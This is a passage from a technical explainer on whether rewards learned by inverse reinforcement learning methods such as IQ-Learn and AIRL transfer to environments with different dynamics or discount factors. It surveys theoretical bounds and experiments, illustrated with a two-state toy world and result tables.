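| Demonstrations | IQ-Learn, recorded data only | IQ-Learn, practising in the environment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 105 | 271 |
| 5 | 120 | 485 |
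| 10 | 211 | 545 |
| 20 | 325 | 735 |
| 50 | – | 926 |

With 50 demonstrations, behavioural cloning scored 325 and GAIL scored 440. IQ-Learn, with a tenth of the data, did better than GAIL. Garg and colleagues conclude that it learns a reward that generalises over goals and acts as a "meta-learner".

These are good results for imitation, but neither experiment tests reward transfer. The lander's engines and the arm's motors work as before, so the transition law doesn't change. If we treat the target as part of the state, the reward function doesn't change either. IQ-Learn also trained from scratch under the test conditions, so it didn't reuse a reward learned elsewhere. Garg and colleagues scored only the imitator's behaviour, so their explanation that a better reward led to the improvement is a conjecture.

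### Why no general guarantee is possible

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward learned from behaviour in one environment can't, in general, be guaranteed to transfer to another. Their result on dynamics covers every model of the expert whose predictions don't change under S'-redistribution of the reward, including models of soft-optimal and perfectly optimal experts. If the new transition law differs from the old one in even a single state, some rewards that fit the expert perfectly have different optimal policies in the new environment. Whatever the expert did, some pairs of rewards that fit are as far apart as the STARC distance allows, so they rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

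A tiny change in the dynamics can do this because, when the reward may depend on the next state, the expert's behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for impossible transitions. Suppose staying in state 0 of the two-state world now leads to state 1 one time in a thousand. The expert's data were consistent with a reward of a million for that transition, which would now add 1,000 to the average reward for staying in state 0. In the swapped world, the four transitions that can happen are the four that couldn't happen before, so the expert's data don't constrain any of their rewards.

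Skalse and Abate prove the same kind of result for any change in the discount factor, however small. The result requires only that the agent's actions affect the next state somewhere, because otherwise the discount factor doesn't affect the best policy. Here the problem comes from potential shaping. If the discount factor changes from γ to γ', shaping leaves an extra term (γ' − γ) E[c(s')], where c can be arbitrarily large.

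These are worst-case results, and an appendix explains how restrictions on the reward can avoid them. If the reward depends only on the state and action, S'-redistribution can't change it, and the theorems about the dynamics no longer apply. Shaping is still possible, as the stored table in the swapped world showed. Restrictions help only if both the true reward and every reward the algorithm returns satisfy them.

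### Small changes

A stored reward that depends only on the state and action can work when the change is small. Suppose each action in the two-state world leads to the wrong state 5% of the time. The probability of choosing the action that usually leads to state 1 is 0.61 for an agent with the true reward and 0.62 for a learner with the smallest-norm reward. The leftover from shaping remains, but it has little effect because the old and new transition laws are so similar.

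Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a theorem using a geometric picture that is easiest to see in the two-state world. A reward there is four numbers, or a point in four-dimensional space. Adding a constant to every reward makes no relevant difference, so we can ignore that direction. The rewards that explain the expert in the original world then form a straight line through the true reward, with d giving the position along the line. In another world with the same true reward, the rewards that explain the expert form another line through the same point. The angle between the two lines measures how different the worlds are for inferring a reward. It is 53° between the original and swapped worlds, but only 2.3° between the original and slippery ones.

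With more states, each line becomes a flat subspace with more dimensions, and two subspaces can have several angles between them, called principal angles. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward learned from one expert transfers to a new environment with a loss that depends on the largest of these angles. The loss, which includes the entropy bonus, is at most

(2/η) max{2ε/σ, D² sin²(θ)},

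where θ is the largest angle, ε is how far the expert is from optimal under the recovered reward, and D is the largest distance between two rewards that the method may return. The constants η and σ depend on the environment and the entropy weight. The theorem assumes that the agent visits every state at least some minimum fraction of the time, whatever policy it follows.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards that depend on the state and action, and they bound their size through D. Without that bound, a small angle wouldn't help, because a point far enough along one line is far from the other line. IQ-Learn's penalty keeps the recovered rewards small, so the bounded case is more realistic for it.

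The practical benefit is modest, however, because the old policy is also nearly optimal when two environments are this similar. In the slippery world, an agent that copies the expert's action probabilities from the original world also chooses the state-1 action with probability 0.62. The guarantee shows that using the recovered reward does little harm after a small change, but not that it works better than reusing the old policy.

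### Learning from more than one environment

Another way to find the true reward is to watch the same expert under different conditions. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to a constant, and so can two discount factors if the conditions are right. Adamczyk and colleagues restate the condition in terms of shaping. The reward stays ambiguous only if some non-constant potential in one environment and some potential in the other change the reward by the same amount everywhere. In our notation, that means

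c(s) − γ E[c(s')] = b(s) − γ' E'[b(s')]

for every state and action, where b, γ' and E' belong to the second environment.

The two-state world passes this test with two discount factors. At γ = 0.9, a reward recovered at γ = 0.5 gives log-odds of 0.9 + 0.4d for heading to state 1. If the expert heads there with probability 0.71, the log-odds are 0.9, so d must be 0. An experimenter can't easily change how much a person cares about the future, but could change a known chance that the task ends after each step, which has the same effect as a lower discount factor.

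Swapping the actions works too. The expert lands in state 1 with probability 0.62 in both worlds, and only d = 0 predicts this in the swapped one. Paul Rolland and colleagues turned the requirement on two environments into a computable test. Each environment's possible shaping terms form the columns of a matrix, and the test computes the rank (the number of independent columns) of the two matrices placed side by side. With n states, the reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1. The swapped pair has two states and a rank of 3, so it meets this condition. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour showed in earlier work that learning the reward up to a constant is also necessary for exact transfer to a general range of new dynamics.

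The rank test assumes that we know the expert's policy exactly, an assumption that matters a great deal with real data. The slippery and swapped worlds both pass the test, so in principle watching the expert in either is equally good, but the slippery world requires far more data. There, the expert would choose the state-1 action with probability 0.611 under the true reward and 0.620 under the smallest-norm reward. Telling these apart with reasonable confidence would take about 10,000 decisions, even if we already knew the expert's policy in the original world perfectly. In the swapped world the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.43, and about 25 decisions would be enough.

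Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an extreme example with two states, a discount factor of 0.9 and a true reward of 1 in state 1. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it slightly. Actions have almost no effect on the next state in either environment, so an expert acts almost at random whether state 1 is rewarded or penalized. The negative of the true reward therefore explains both experts almost perfectly, although the pair of environments passes the rank test. In a new environment where the agent can choose to remain in state 1, a learner with this negated reward tries to leave.

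Their remedy is to replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Every pair of environments shares the direction in which all rewards rise together, so the smallest principal angle is always zero. The next one, θ₂, measures how sharply the two families cross. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the recovered reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

ε / (ησ sin²(θ₂/2)).

We can picture each family as a line whose thickness represents the uncertainty from limited data. Two such lines that cross at a wide angle overlap in a small region around the true reward. If they are nearly parallel, the overlap is long and thin, so a reward far from the true one can fit both experts. The value of sin²(θ₂/2) is 0.2 for the swapped pair and about 0.0004 for the slippery pair, so the bound on the loss is about 480 times larger for the slippery pair.

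The constants make the bound hard to use in practice. With the usual entropy bonus, σ can shrink exponentially with the horizon, and the bound contains a factor of exp(2R/((1 − γ)τ)), where R is the largest reward and τ is the entropy weight. With R = τ = 1 and γ = 0.99, this factor is e^200, or about 10^87. The bound covers the worst case and gives only sufficient conditions for transfer.

The experiments use a gridworld with wind, where the agent moves as intended with probability 1 − β and otherwise gets pushed one step further by the wind. One expert had a north wind and the other an east wind. β ranged from 0.01 to 1, and each expert provided between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations. New agents then trained on the recovered reward in two other environments, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the actions rearranged, much like the swapped two-state world. Stronger wind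 made the angle between the experts' environments larger, and the reward transferred better, as the theory predicts.

### Choosing where to watch the expert

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing environments that reveal more about the reward. It is intended for settings such as a robotics lab, which can easily change the mass or friction of an object but needs a skilled person for every demonstration.

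The method first collects expert demonstrations in a fixed list of environments, one at a time, until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then collects a demonstration in whichever environment would add the most information. An environment is informative about a change in the reward if the expert's behaviour there would respond strongly to that change. The method gives priority to environments that are informative about the most uncertain parts of the reward.

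Villin and colleagues prove that after the warm-up, the worst loss over the environments on the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, and that this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments that aren't on the list, parts of the reward that none of the listed environments reveal may add an error that more demonstrations can't reduce. The theory assumes finitely many states and actions, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and an entropy-regularised expert whose entropy weight is known.

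One experiment used random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in lists of 10. The table gives the worst loss over 1,000 new environments after 100 demonstrations, multiplied by 100. It covers lists whose environments were all about equally different from one another and lists where the differences varied. "Environment design" is an earlier method that picks environments where the current reward estimate is likely to do worst.

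| Method | Equally different | Differences vary |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
| Active choice after warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Environment design | 3.3 | 16.5 |
| Each environment in turn | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.1 | 20.0 |
| Reward learned in one environment | 18.2 | 24.4 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.6 | 96.1 |

The rows for behavioural cloning and for a reward learned in one environment are relevant to IQ-Learn. In both columns, the cloned policy did better in new environments than a policy trained on the reward. A reward learned in a single environment therefore does not necessarily transfer better than the behaviour it came from, even when a careful method recovers it. Choosing environments well helped most when some differed more than others. When they were all about equally different, the method used them about equally often,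 and taking each in turn did almost as well.

In another experiment, the agent had to reach one of three goals in a maze of 49 cells, and the method chose from 100 random mazes. Active choice without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that taking the mazes in turn reached with 100. It often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. These mazes are useful because, in an open area with no reachable goal, an expert that wanders at random shows that all the cells it can reach are worth the same.

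The two-state world shows why random behaviour can be informative. Suppose both actions stop working, so that the next state is random whatever the agent does. The agent can then prefer one action only because of its immediate reward. Under the true reward, the expert chooses each action half the time. Under the smallest-norm reward, it would choose "switch" in state 0 and "stay" in state 1, each with probability 0.60, so observing the expert would rule out that reward.

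### AIRL's transfer experiments

The best-known experiments on reward transfer predate most of this theory. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) used AIRL to train a reward in one environment, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in another. In one task, a point had to reach a goal in a maze whose walls moved between training and testing. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot learned to run, then had to run with two of its legs disabled and shrunk, which required a different gait. The scores below come from the changed environments, and higher is better.

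| Method | Maze | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on the state only | −8.8 | 130 |
| AIRL, reward depends on the state and action | −31.2 | −41 |
| Policy copied by GAIL and reused | −29.9 | −59 |
| New policy trained on the true reward | −8.5 | 316 |

The state-only reward was nearly as good as the true reward in the maze and earned less than half as much on the robot. The version that could also depend on the action did about as badly as the copied policy. We'd expect this from the two-state world, because a reward that can depend on the action can absorb the expert's habits, including those that make sense only under the old dynamics. The state-only restriction prevents this, provided the true reward depends only on the state.

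AIRL's guarantee also requires the environment's states to be connected in a certain way, which a researcher can't check without knowing the transition probabilities. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats the unknown transition matrix as random and uses random matrix theory to argue that AIRL can recover a transferable reward with high probability. The paper attributes poor transfer in practice to the reinforcement learning algorithm that AIRL uses during training, and reports better results from using one algorithm in the original environment and another in the new one.

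The argument is plausible for random environments, where only a constant potential is likely to have the same average over next states for every action. But real environments have structure, like the world that alternates between day and night whatever the agent does, and that kind of structure breaks the condition.

### What could work for rewards computed from Q

Some of these results could apply to IQ-Learn, but only to its averaged reward, stored before the dynamics change. The guarantee for small changes covers this stored reward if the expert is still close to optimal under that reward despite the penalty, and if the other conditions hold. The guarantee doesn't cover the transition form of the reward, which changes with the dynamics and always gives back the old policy.

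The results for two environments take more work to apply, because Q depends on the dynamics and one Q-function can't describe the expert in both. We could train a separate Q in each environment and then look for potentials that make the two recovered rewards agree. For the original and swapped worlds, this gives four equations, one for each state and action, in four unknown soft values. In every solution, the soft value of state 1 is exactly 1 higher than that of state 0 in both worlds, and the reward is (0, 0, 1, 1) plus a constant. With real data the equations wouldn't hold exactly, so we'd have to find the best fit, which would be reliable only if the angle between the environments were wide. We'd also need a model of the dynamics in each environment to average over next states.

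Published attempts at this are hard to find. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, like Villin and colleagues, test their own algorithms on small tabular problems and do not include IQ-Learn. The closest test is in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, which moved IQ-Learn's reward to a simulated robot with changed dynamics. The paper reports that IQ-Learn failed and attributes the failure to the dependence of Q on the original dynamics. That test used demonstrations from a single environment, so it doesn't show how well a reward learned from two environments would have transferred.
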